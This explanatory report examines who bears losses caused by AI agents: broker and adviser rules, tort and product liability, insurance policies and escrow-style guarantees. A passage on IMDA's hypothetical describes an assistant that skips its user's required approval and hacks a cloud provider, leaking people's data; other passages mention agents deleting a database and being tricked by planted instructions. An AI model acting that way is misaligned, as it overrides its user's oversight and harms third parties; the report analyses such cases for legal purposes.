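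Supervision raises a similar problem. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, requires brokers to supervise their staff and their business, and has suggested safeguards for firms that use AI agents. An outside agent is not on the broker's staff, but accepting its orders is part of the broker's business, and a broker could hardly ignore an account that placed the same order 400 times an hour. Brokers must also seek the best reasonably available price for an order, and that duty seems to apply whether a person or an agent placed it.

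The agent's developer might be an investment adviser, which US law defines as anyone in the business of advising others, for pay, about buying or selling securities. A company selling an agent that studies a customer's holdings and picks shares seems to fit. A company selling a general AI model, which customers might use to trade or to plan a holiday, can argue that it is in a different business. In July, the Husch Blackwell lawyers on LexBlog asked whether the adviser would be the developer, the platform that deploys the agent or the firm that licenses it to users. They expect the SEC to decide case by case and years of litigation to follow.

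Registration would give users only limited help in recovering their losses. A registered adviser owes its clients duties of care and loyalty, and the SEC can inspect and punish it. But in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v Lewis* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that clients suing under the Investment Advisers Act can only cancel the advisory contract and recover what they paid for the advice. A user who paid $20 a month for an agent that lost $15,000 might get back a year's fees, or $240. To recover the $15,000, the user would need a claim under some other law.

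Fraud and market manipulation are harder still to prove, because they usually require evidence of what someone intended or recklessly ignored. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it. LexBlog notes that if an agent discovers by itself that such orders move prices in its favour, it is unclear who had the intention. The traders it deceived lose money even if nobody planned the scheme.

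### The House letter and the SEC's silence

Bill Foster and Brad Sherman raised many of these points with the SEC in a letter on 23 June, which several other House Democrats also signed (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). The letter contains 13 questions, including whether using an outside agent reduces any of a broker's obligations, when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser, and what liability developers bear. The signers also ask whether the SEC approved any of the new services in advance, and whether it has required limits on funding or order size, transaction logs or a process for customer disputes.

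The letter urges the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal, withdrawn in June 2025, on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software. The proposal would have addressed software that steered customers towards products that paid the firm more. It would have done much less for a customer whose agent had no conflict of interest but bought ten times as many shares as the customer wanted.

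The members asked for written answers by 31 July. Two weeks later, elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, could find no public reply. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chair Paul Atkins warned that the agency can stifle innovation when it is too slow, too rigid or too ready to treat new things as suspect. His remarks don't answer any of the 13 questions, but they make new restrictions on brokers look unlikely in the near future.

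### Many agents making the same trade

One question in the letter is about herding, where many agents buy or sell the same thing at the same time. Agents built on the same model have learned from the same data, so they may react to a news story in the same way. The letter presents this only as a possibility, and most of the evidence comes from older and much simpler programs.

In May 2010, falling prices triggered thousands of stop-loss orders, and the resulting sales pushed prices down further. Something similar seems to have happened after Citigroup's error in 2022. John Plassard, a director at the Swiss bank Mirabaud, told Bloomberg that the real problem was the algorithms and stop orders that the mistake had set off. Both episodes support the idea that automatic orders can trigger one another. They are much weaker evidence about AI agents, because an agent can weigh a falling price against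 other information, whereas a stop-loss order just sells.

Knight's failure gives some idea of how much trading it takes to move a price. In 75 stocks, Knight did more than 20% of the trading during the 45 minutes and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of these, it did over half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Retail agents would rarely do that much of the trading in one of the largest companies' shares, but they might in a small company's.

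Suppose 10,000 people each hold $5,000 of shares in a small company, and their agents all run on the same model. After a false report that the company faked its accounts, every agent sells within a few minutes. Together they sell $50 million of a stock that perhaps trades $20 million on an ordinary day. In practice the agents would act less uniformly, because users have different instructions, amounts of cash and models, and some require approval for each trade. How much this variety would protect the market depends on how many users keep the default settings, which only brokers can check, using their own records.

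If the agents sold before the report was corrected, at an average of 8% below the earlier price, each user would lose $400 and the group $4 million. The exchange would probably let the trades stand, since an 8% fall in a low-priced share is within the 10% threshold. The buyers would keep the gain when the price recovered, and each user's claim would be too small to be worth taking to arbitration alone.

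## When a claim for negligence or a defective product can recover money alone

Someone who loses money through an AI agent and gets nothing back from the seller, the bank or the exchange may still be able to sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. A negligence claim requires proof that someone failed to take reasonable care, but in a product liability claim the maker of a defective product can owe compensation without having been careless. Both kinds of claim developed around injuries and damaged property, and most claims for purely financial loss fail.

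In negligence, the obstacle is the economic loss rule, which stops strangers from suing when someone else's accident costs them only money, and stops buyers from suing in tort when a product merely fails to meet their expectations.

### Losses to strangers

In the summer of 1917, a dry dock company carelessly damaged the propeller of the steamship *Bjornefjord*, putting the ship out of service for two weeks. The company settled with the ship's owners, but a firm that had chartered the ship also sued for the loss of its use. The US Supreme Court rejected the firm's claim in *Robins Dry Dock v Flint* (1927). Justice Holmes wrote that damaging one person's property does not generally make the wrongdoer liable to someone else merely because they had a contract with the owner that the wrongdoer knew nothing about.

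English courts draw a similar line, which can divide the losses from a single accident. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a factory while its furnace was melting metal. The spoiled batch lost £368 in value and would have earned £400 in profit. The power stayed off for over 14 hours, so the factory also lost £1,767 of profit on four batches it never started. The Court of Appeal awarded the £368 and the £400, which followed from physical damage, but not the £1,767. Lord Denning thought it fairer for many people to bear a small loss each than for one contractor to bear them all. Edmund Davies, dissenting, saw no good reason to treat the £1,767 differently from the £400, since the contractors could have foreseen both.

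The usual justification is the danger of unlimited claims, and its best-known statement is Cardozo's (1931) in *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified that a rubber importer was worth about $1.07 million when it was insolvent. The auditors had missed $706,843 of invented sales that an employee of the importer had added to the books. They supplied 32 copies of the certified balance sheet without knowing who would see them. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on one copy, lent the importer money and lost it. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for negligence, but New York's highest court overturned the award because one careless mistake could otherwise expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court allowed a new trial on whether the auditors had committed fraud.

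The car rental companies that lost bookings when an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database are in much the same position as the firm that chartered the *Bjornefjord*. The rental companies had contracts with PocketOS, but not with the agent's provider or the model developer.

### Losses from a disappointing product

In *East River Steamship v Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered four supertankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines for more than $8 million in repairs and lost income. The turbines had damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in tort to prevent a product from damaging itself. It reasoned that the customers had received less than they paid for, which warranties exist to cover, and that if tort law covered such losses too, contract law "would drown in a sea of tort". *East River* was a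 maritime case and did not bind the states, but most of them follow a similar rule.

In 2022, California's Supreme Court applied the idea to services in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank*, in which a homeowner accused his bank of carelessly handling his requests to modify a mortgage. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye explained that allowing the claim would upset what the parties had agreed and make contracts less reliable. The contract would matter less if a "disappointed buyer" could drop it and sue in tort instead, according to a passage quoted in Freeman Mathis & Gary's *California Supreme Court clarifies economic loss rule*.

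Most business losses from AI agents are purely financial. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a retailer whose AI system badly underestimates Christmas demand, costing it millions in sales. In most American states, the retailer would have to rely on its contract with the system's supplier, as would the firm whose AI purchasing agent ordered 500 parts instead of 50.

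English law allows more of these claims. In *Henderson v Merrett Syndicates* (1995), the House of Lords allowed investors to sue the managers of their insurance business in negligence even where the two sides had a contract. The contract can still exclude or limit the claim, so even if the economic loss rule does not bar an English customer's claim, the provider's liability cap may limit what the customer recovers.

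### Whether the reasons apply to a consumer's agent

Fear of unlimited claims is a poor reason to stop users from suing the provider of their agent, because the provider knows who its users are and can limit what the agent spends. If 10,000 people each allow an agent to spend up to $2,000, they can lose at most $20 million in total. Owing that much could ruin a small provider, and Clyde & Co warns insurers that one defect in a widely used model could produce many claims at once. But Cardozo was worried about liability that nobody could measure in advance, and this provider can calculate the most it could owe.

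The fear is more reasonable when strangers sue. An agent that knocks out a booking website for an afternoon may cause losses for the site's customers, the businesses they meant to visit and those businesses' suppliers. But sometimes the strangers harmed are few and easy to identify. An agent allegedly pushed another customer out of a fitness class in Australia, and a court could compensate that one person without opening the way to thousands of other claims.

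There is some reason to respect a contract even when the buyer could not negotiate its terms. A user pays only $20 a month partly because the provider accepts so little risk, and a successful tort claim would give that user a guarantee that no subscriber had paid for. But courts defer to contracts mainly because the parties chose how to divide the risk, and a consumer who ticked a box to accept the terms had very little say in that.

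The case for the rule is weakest when the buyer has little bargaining power. The shipping companies in *East River* could have negotiated a better warranty or paid more for one, but consumers usually can't. California's judges disagreed about this in *Seely v White Motor* (1965), in which the buyer of a truck that bounced violently sued its manufacturer. Roger Traynor, writing for the majority, thought the law could fairly leave a consumer with the risk that a product would not meet their economic expectations, unless the manufacturer had promised that it would. White Motor had made such a promise, so the buyer won on the warranty. Raymond Peters would have let ordinary consumers recover such losses in tort, because they lack a business's power to bargain.

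Traynor's view depends on consumers being able to find a seller who will make the promise. The big retail brokers leave that risk with the customer, which favours Peters' view for now. But adopting it would help mainly in places where consumer law also strikes down liability caps, because a cap normally covers negligence as well as breach of contract.

### Careless statements and other exceptions

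The most useful exception covers careless statements. In *Glanzer v Shepard* (1922), a seller of beans hired a public weigher, who overstated their weight on a certificate. The buyer paid too much and recovered the difference from the weigher, even though the two had no contract. Unlike the auditors in *Ultramares*, the weigher knew exactly who would rely on the certificate and what for.

England adopted a similar principle in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank replied that the client was good for its ordinary business. The agency relied on this and lost about £17,000 when the client failed. The House of Lords held that a person who takes on responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to someone who reasonably relies on it. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given its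 answer "without responsibility".

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the bereavement fare case, the tribunal applied this kind of liability to a chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found this remarkable and treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website. It held that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

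Air Canada also argued that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. The sum is small, and a small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. But the case shows that a claimant can recover purely financial loss without proving why an AI system went wrong. Moffatt had a screenshot of the false statement, so nobody had to examine the software.

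An English claimant might find it harder to recover purely financial losses. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges and lawyers, published a non-binding statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. An earlier draft said that nobody is liable for economic harm without a "special relationship" in which one party has voluntarily assumed a responsibility to the other, according to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* explains that the draft mentioned the Canadian decision but left open whether an English court would agree.

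Under the final statement, the result depends largely on how the business presents its chatbot. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that a court is likely to attribute the chatbot's statements to the business if the business presents it as speaking with its authority. That is less likely if the business clearly labels the answers as AI-generated and says that nobody has reviewed them. The company that makes the underlying model is unlikely to count as having made the statements.

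This exception applies more easily to an agent's advice than to its actions. If an agent tells its user that a ticket is refundable and the user approves the purchase, the user can point to a false statement. If the agent silently buys the wrong ticket, there may be no statement to rely on. Providers can also disclaim responsibility, as the bank did in *Hedley Byrne*. Public, for example, tells customers not to rely on its trading tool's output.

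The economic loss rule does not bar claims for fraud either. A provider that knew its agent often placed wrong orders and hid this from customers could face a claim for deceit, but the customers would have to prove what its staff knew.

### What product liability covers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Solicitors Journal notes that the directive treats software and AI systems as products, with or without hardware. Claimants must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they do not have to prove negligence. The directive makes proof easier because it lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

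For most victims of an agent's mistake, the difficulty is the list of damage. The directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the claimant does not use for professional purposes

The directive's preamble states that pure economic loss cannot by itself trigger liability. Suppose an agent deletes a family's photographs and overspends by €500. The family can claim the cost of recovering the photographs but not the €500. PocketOS could not use the directive even for its lost data, because it is a company and used the data for professional purposes.

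Agents already on the market stay under the older rules, although a substantial software update can count as placing a new product on the market. Each country's own law still governs claims for purely financial loss. French law, for instance, has no general bar on compensating such loss when it is caused by fault, while German negligence law usually does not compensate it.

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is narrower still, imposing strict liability only for injury and damage to private property. It probably does not apply to software unless the software is part of a physical product. Clyde & Co suggests that the Act may cover a smart fridge but probably not a standalone AI system. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing how the Act treats pure software. But adding software to the Act would not help someone who has lost only money unless Parliament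 also changed the types of damage it covers.

American law has the same two gaps. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product, though this is changing. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, after the death of a 14-year-old user. But even if an AI agent counts as a product, a customer who has lost only money still has to overcome the rule in *East River*.

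The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would address both gaps. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. As introduced, its definition of harm includes financial injury. It would also restrict developers' ability to limit their liability by contract. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes first.

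### The assistant that broke into a cloud provider

Singapore's IMDA asked its group of lawyers to work through a hypothetical case in which the victims have no contract with the agent's provider. Alice uses a general-purpose assistant from Company Y and has instructed it to ask her before making any purchase or taking any high-impact action. She tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The assistant needs her card details, which are in a document stored with a cloud provider, Z, but Z's service is down for maintenance.

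The agent hacks into Z's servers. The hack prolongs the outage, which costs Z money, and accidentally publishes other people's documents. Criminals use the leaked information to steal some of those people's identities. In its written reasoning, the agent labeled the hack a high-impact action that required Alice's approval, but noted that she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

**Duty of care.** The lawyers generally agreed that carelessness by any company in the chain could foreseeably harm Z and the people whose data leaked. The harder question was whether the companies' relationship with those victims was close enough to create a duty. One objection is that if Company Y owes a duty to Z, it may owe one to anyone its agent could hack. The best answer is that companies release these agents to huge numbers of people and routinely fix their security flaws, so they should have possible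 victims in mind. The objection applies more strongly to the model developer and the company that supplied the browser tool, which are further from Alice's errand.

Singapore is a relatively good place to bring this claim. Since *Spandeck Engineering v Defence Science & Technology Agency* (2007), its courts have used one test for physical and financial harm, so Z's claim would not fail automatically because the loss is purely financial. In England, Z's claims against Company Y and the model developer would probably both fail without a special relationship. Under the UK statement, a duty is easier to establish when the harm is physical. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, but developers of general-purpose models usually are not when the use was unforeseeable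 or insufficiently tested.

Alice is a special case because she may have a storage contract with Z. If that contract makes her responsible for anything that uses her account, Z may not need to prove negligence.

A party breaches its duty by failing to take reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable depends on what that party controlled. The model developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and could have disclosed how often the model fails to ask for confirmation. Company Y could have tested the finished assistant for the same faults and built in approval steps. The browser tool worked correctly, so its supplier was careless only if the tool should have blocked this kind of activity, for instance by blacklisting a website known to be harmful.

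The lawyers suggested judging Alice as a reasonable non-technical user. She had given a sensible instruction, and a duty to watch the agent constantly would defeat the purpose of having one. Z had taken industry-standard security measures, which should protect it from a claim by its customers and from a reduction in its own damages. Those measures could stop being enough as agents become common and companies learn to defend against them. The lawyers also accepted that the hack could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care, in which case a negligence claim would fail against all of them.

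**Causation.** Alice has a good defence even if her instruction could have been clearer, because the agent's reasoning suggests that it would have ignored a clearer one. The agent's reasoning also helps Z against Company Y, because it suggests that an approval step the agent could not bypass would probably have stopped the hack. But an agent's reasoning can be inaccurate, so neither side can safely rely on it alone. The identity theft victims have an extra problem because the criminals' deliberate choices came between the leak and the loss.

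**Remoteness.** A defendant is liable only for types of harm that were reasonably foreseeable at the time of the breach, however the harm came about. IMDA's example is a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. Its deployer may not have foreseen theft but would have foreseen that the agent could cause financial loss. But nobody normally expects an errand about a fitness class to shut down a cloud service. Some of the lawyers replied that everyone now knows agents behave unexpectedly, while others thought this too vague to count as foreseeing a type of harm. Each published incident makes the next one easier to foresee, which helps claimants.

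The UK statement leans towards liability on this point. According to Whittaker, developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously unless the harm was unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the more a system can do without human input, the likelier its developer is to be liable for its actions. But A&O Shearman highlights the statement's reservation that courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems without developing the law further. Greater autonomy reduces the user's share of the blame, but it also makes the harm harder for anyone else to foresee.

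### Proving whose fault it was

An agent may overspend because the user's prompt was ambiguous, because the provider left out a confirmation step or because the model follows instructions poorly. The claimant has to show which of these caused the loss but usually has only the prompt. The provider and the model developer hold the logs, the code and the training data, and may call them trade secrets. Even with complete access, the claimant may be unable to prove the cause, because there is no accepted standard for how much training data is enough for a given task. Some of the lawyers IMDA convened thought courts could handle this as they handle other complicated evidence. Others thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to identify what went wrong.

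The usual test is whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. According to A&O Shearman, the UK statement suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards. Suppose an expert gives an agent the same shopping task 100 times and it overspends in 40 runs. With a confirmation step, it overspends in only one. The missing step therefore explains about 39 of every 40 failures, or 97.5%, which easily meets the balance of probabilities standard (more likely than not). If a better-trained model still overspends in 30 runs, better training would have prevented only about 10 of every 40 failures, or 25%, so the claim against the model developer for poor training fails on that evidence.

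Such experiments require access to the same version of the agent, which the provider may have replaced by trial. An expert could easily cost more than the $6,750 the firm lost on its surplus parts.

English courts can help claimants who struggle to prove causation by drawing inferences against a defendant that failed to keep records, or by asking whether its carelessness materially contributed to the damage. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords went further and allowed workers exposed to asbestos by several employers to recover from any employer that had materially increased their risk. No court has yet extended that exception beyond personal injury. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the UK statement, told the Law Gazette that the gap over causation was more theoretical than real. That may be true of a claim for millions, but the cost of proof will stop most consumers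 and small firms before a court considers any of these doctrines.

The table applies these rules to some of the losses described so far.

| Claimant | Claim | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Firm whose agent ordered 500 parts | Negligence, against the provider | Economic loss rule in most US states; liability cap in England |
| Customer who relied on a company's chatbot | Negligent misstatement, against the company | A clear disclaimer, or a finding that relying on the answer was unreasonable |
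| EU consumer whose agent overspent | Product liability, against the manufacturer | The directive does not cover money alone |
| EU consumer whose agent deleted family photographs | Product liability, against the manufacturer | Proving the defect, though a court may presume it |
| Rental company that lost bookings when its supplier's database disappeared | Negligence, against the agent's provider | A stranger's purely financial loss |
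| Cloud provider that an agent hacked | Negligence, against the agent's provider | No close relationship, and harm that may have been unforeseeable |
| Person whose identity criminals stole after the hack | Negligence, against the agent's provider | The same, plus the criminals' own acts |

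## Whether insurance or a guarantee covers the loss

If a firm can't recover a loss caused by its AI agent from anyone else, its insurance may not cover the loss either. Most businesses carry several policies, but each covers a particular kind of event, and a wrong order that the agent places through the firm's own account may not fall under any of them.

A firm checking a policy should first find out whether the policy covers the firm's own losses or only claims that others bring against the firm. The firm should then look for the event that triggers payment, the exclusions, and the deductible, which is the part of each loss that the firm bears itself.

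### What triggers the usual policies

Commercial general liability insurance pays when someone claims against the insured firm for bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. It doesn't cover the loss of the firm whose agent ordered 500 parts instead of 50, because that firm hasn't injured anyone and nobody is suing it.

Professional liability and technology errors and omissions (E&O) policies cover financial loss, but usually that of the policyholder's customer. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes the technology version as covering negligent acts, errors or omissions in supplying products and services. The firm was buying parts, which doesn't fit that description. The agent's provider may have such a policy, but it would pay only what the provider legally owes, which a liability cap may limit to $240.

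Cyber insurance covers the firm's own losses too. A guide from the insurer Chubb lists the usual triggers as a privacy event or a failure of network security. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that the policies are worded for losses caused by an intruder, so an agent that deletes its own firm's records with valid credentials may not trigger coverage. The same applies to an agent that orders parts with the firm's own login.

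Crime insurance requires the loss to result from a crime, such as someone impersonating a supplier. It often covers theft by employees, and The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026) mentions a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee but had to use a special policy instead. Even if the insurer had agreed, employee cover normally pays for dishonesty, not for mistakes such as a wrong quantity.

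The table applies these triggers to four losses, before any AI exclusion.

| Loss | General liability | Professional or technology errors | Cyber | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent orders 500 parts instead of 50 | No | No | No | No |
| Chatbot misinforms a customer, who claims | No | Possibly | No | No |
| Agent deletes its own firm's database | No | Only for customers' claims | Doubtful without an intruder | No |
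| Criminal tricks the agent into paying | No | No | Possibly, if planted instructions count as a break-in | Possibly, if the policy covers instructions given to software |

Lawyers who act for policyholders are more hopeful about existing cover. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), for example, suggests that cyber or property insurance may respond when a logistics platform fails and disrupts a supply chain. Such cover is worth checking after an outage, but it doesn't help much with an order that went through exactly as the agent sent it.

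### The exclusions for 2026

The best-known AI exclusions do not reduce the cover that the firm in the example had. In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest applies to all three kinds of claim that these policies cover, if the claim arises from generative AI. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reproduces the wording, which defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, so almost any agent built on a language model fits. The exclusion matters to the owner of a delivery robot that hits a van, but it hardly affects a firm that bought too many parts, because general liability policies never covered purely financial loss.

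Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, did not know how many insurers had adopted them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). No leading court case had interpreted them by then.

"Absolute" exclusions matter more here because insurers attach them to policies that cover financial loss. The insurer W. R. Berkley introduced one for E&O, directors' and fiduciary policies. In April, the lawyer Hopkins showed London insurers a specimen clause in *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026) that excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. The clause specifically mentions promises made by a chatbot. An airline with that clause in its professional liability policy would probably have to pay a claim like Jake Moffatt's itself.

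Some insurers limit AI cover instead of excluding it. The Stack's *You've put AI everywhere but can you insure against AI going wrong* gives the example of a $5 million E&O policy that pays at most $25,000 for AI problems. Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook* quotes a real policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the customer's use of generative AI, but adds that such terms are sometimes negotiable.

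### Policies written for agents

A policy that the insurer Cowbell launched in November comes closest to covering the order for 500 parts. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the policy covers a small American business's own losses as well as claims by others. The triggers include an AI tool that exceeds its authorised scope or acts without a required approval. The firm would have to show what it had authorised, so it should write down a limit of 50 parts beforehand. If the agent had bought 50 parts at a terrible price, the firm would need a different trigger, perhaps "inaccurate" outputs.

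Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis. State guarantee funds, which pay claims when a licensed insurer fails, generally don't cover such policies.

Other AI policies cover only claims by third parties. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* offers cover for other people's financial losses from AI errors and for claims arising from agents' mistakes. That would help a provider whose customers sued it, but not the firm with the surplus parts. The Stack also reports that Armilla's cover was unlikely to pay for a single incident, because the AI had to perform worse than initially expected over a period, for instance with an error rate that rose from 5% to 15%. If an agent was already expected to get one order in 20 wrong, mistakenly ordering 500 parts might not meet that test.

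The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells insurance together with an audit. Its auditors try to make an agent fail or leak data, and the price of the cover depends on the results, according to Fortune (2025). *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists AIUC's cover at $50 million and Armilla's at $25 million. It also compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a public position on 461 of these pairings. They claimed to offer cover in 53% of the 461 and excluded it in 20%, and the rest were unclear. The 53% is an upper bound because it is based on what insurers advertise, not on what their contracts would pay.

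Even a policy with the right trigger may pay little. With a $5,000 deductible, the insurer would pay $1,750 of the $6,750 loss and the firm would bear the other 74%. If such a loss happened once in 20 years, this cover would pay an average of $87.50 a year, probably less than it would cost the firm. The same policy would pay $45,000 towards a $50,000 cloud bill, if it covered runaway spending at all. Leung and colleagues found that AI policies mostly don't address attacks that run up a victim's computing costs.

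### Refunds, escrow and bonds

A provider could promise to pay for its agent's mistakes, as American Express plans to do for some cardholders. The customer then doesn't have to prove negligence, but is paid only if the wording of the promise covers the loss and the provider has the money. Munich Re's aiSure, which has operated since 2018, addresses the risk that the provider can't pay. The provider guarantees its AI's performance to customers, and the insurer covers what the provider owes under the guarantee. Munich Re aims the product mainly at model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, so it is better suited to a forecasting system that gets worse over a year than to an agent that places one bad order.

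Escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until someone has checked the work, protects only the fee. If the firm had put a $20 fee into escrow, it would have gotten the $20 back but would still own 450 parts it didn't want.

When an agent handles the customer's own money, someone also has to guarantee that money. The construction industry has long used performance bonds for this, under which a surety company agrees to pay the client if the builder doesn't finish the job.

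### The Agentic Risk Standard

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, combine escrow with a kind of bond in a set of open-source payment rules called the Agentic Risk Standard. For a job such as writing a report, the rules require only escrow. For a job that puts the customer's money at risk, the customer can also buy protection from an underwriter, a company that accepts the risk for a premium. In their example, a user called Andy wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars:

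1. Andy and the provider sign an agreement that fixes the task, a $2 fee and the test for success. Andy's fee goes into escrow.
2. The underwriter quotes a premium of $0.20 and requires the provider to post $1 as collateral. Andy pays the premium and the provider posts the $1.
3. The payment system releases Andy's $10. The provider exchanges it and submits the bank's receipt.
4. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the job succeeded, the provider collects the fee and gets its collateral back.
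5. If the job failed, Andy gets the fee back and can claim his loss from the underwriter, up to the policy's limit.

If Andy turns down the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, Andy can still go ahead by formally accepting the whole risk.

Suppose the provider loses all $10 and the policy covers it. The provider's collateral pays the first $1 and the underwriter pays $9, so Andy is out only his $0.20 premium. At these prices, the underwriter breaks even if about one exchange in 45 fails this way. (The amounts are only for illustration. Nobody would pay $2.20 to exchange $10.)

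The evaluator can judge this case easily by checking whether the receipt matches the agreement. An order for 500 parts under an agreement for 50 would be just as easy to judge. A request for "a good cheap flight" would be harder, and the standard leaves the parties to write their own test.

The standard might also have prevented the order for 500. The system releases only the amount in the agreement, so the agent would have had $2,000 to spend, not $20,000. The firm could still lose money if the seller shipped all 500 on credit and the contract required the firm to pay.

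### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues tested the underwriting rules in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. They chose the failure rates, which averaged 15%, rather than estimating them from real agents. The underwriter charged its expected loss after collateral, plus a margin. For a $100 job with a 10% chance of failure and $40 of collateral, the expected loss is 10% of $60, or $6. With a 100% margin, the premium is $12.

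With no margin, users bought cover for 45% of jobs, and their losses fell by 61% compared with a market that had no underwriter. With a 100% margin, they bought cover for only 13%, and losses fell by 24%. The loss figures count money lost on failed jobs but not premiums, so they overstate how much better off users were. Failures also fell, partly because risky providers refused to post collateral, which stopped some bad jobs from going ahead. The fall was between 12% and 23%, with no clear link to the size of the margin.

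The underwriter that charged no margin finished with a deficit of $1,412. Its premium breaks even on average under the simulation's formulas, so the deficit was bad luck. But an underwriter that only breaks even on average has no cushion against such losses. With a 10% margin, the simulated underwriter finished with a surplus of $3,419.

Misjudging the risk cost far more. An underwriter that failed to spot any danger charged nothing, attracted 82% of jobs and ended with a $67,483 deficit. Users were very well protected until the underwriter ran out of money. Hua and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is estimating the risk, not moving the money.

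### Why insurers struggle to price the risk

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but few claims have involved agents. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, notes that public loss data are limited. Those data also go out of date when a provider replaces the model.

The harder problem is that many customers' agents run on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $50,000. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $500,000, and can charge each firm $50 plus a margin. If the failures are independent, it will get more than 20 claims only about once in 600 years, so $1 million is nearly always enough to cover a year's claims.

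If all the firms use one model, and a single fault hits them all once in 1,000 years, the average cost is still $500,000 a year, but the insurer owes $500 million in the year that happens. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Some insurers therefore exclude any AI failure that affects many customers at once, and Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such losses across insurers.

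AIUC's July report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, nevertheless argues that insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry shares incident data and agrees on standards. It also describes a scenario in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. Critics pointed out in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that AIUC sells this kind of insurance. It therefore benefits if businesses believe both claims.

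Zhu argues, more modestly, that insurers can cover agents without much claims history. Cyber insurers began that way, relying on scenarios and on checks of each customer's defences. An insurer can similarly ask what an agent may do, who has to approve its actions and which systems it can change. Logs then help to show whether the agent exceeded its authority. The start-up Harbor is trying a version of this, with plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

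Logs don't make failures less likely to happen together, but a hard limit on spending reduces the damage when they do. If none of the 10,000 firms' agents could lose more than $5,000, the worst year would cost $50 million instead of $500 million. That risk is much easier to insure, but a small firm would have less reason to buy the insurance, since its agent's loss could never exceed a $5,000 deductible.

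## How to cap what an agent can lose

A firm whose AI agent can lose only a small amount has less need to buy insurance or sue anyone. An exposure limit caps how much an agent can spend or lose, and something other than the AI model enforces it. With a limit in place, the firm knows in advance how bad a failure can get, though the agent is no more reliable.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

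The simplest safeguard is to state a spending limit in the agent's instructions, such as "never spend more than $2,500". This costs nothing, and the agent will often follow it. But the agent can get the limit wrong, just as the agent in the earlier example ordered 500 parts after the firm had told it to buy 50.

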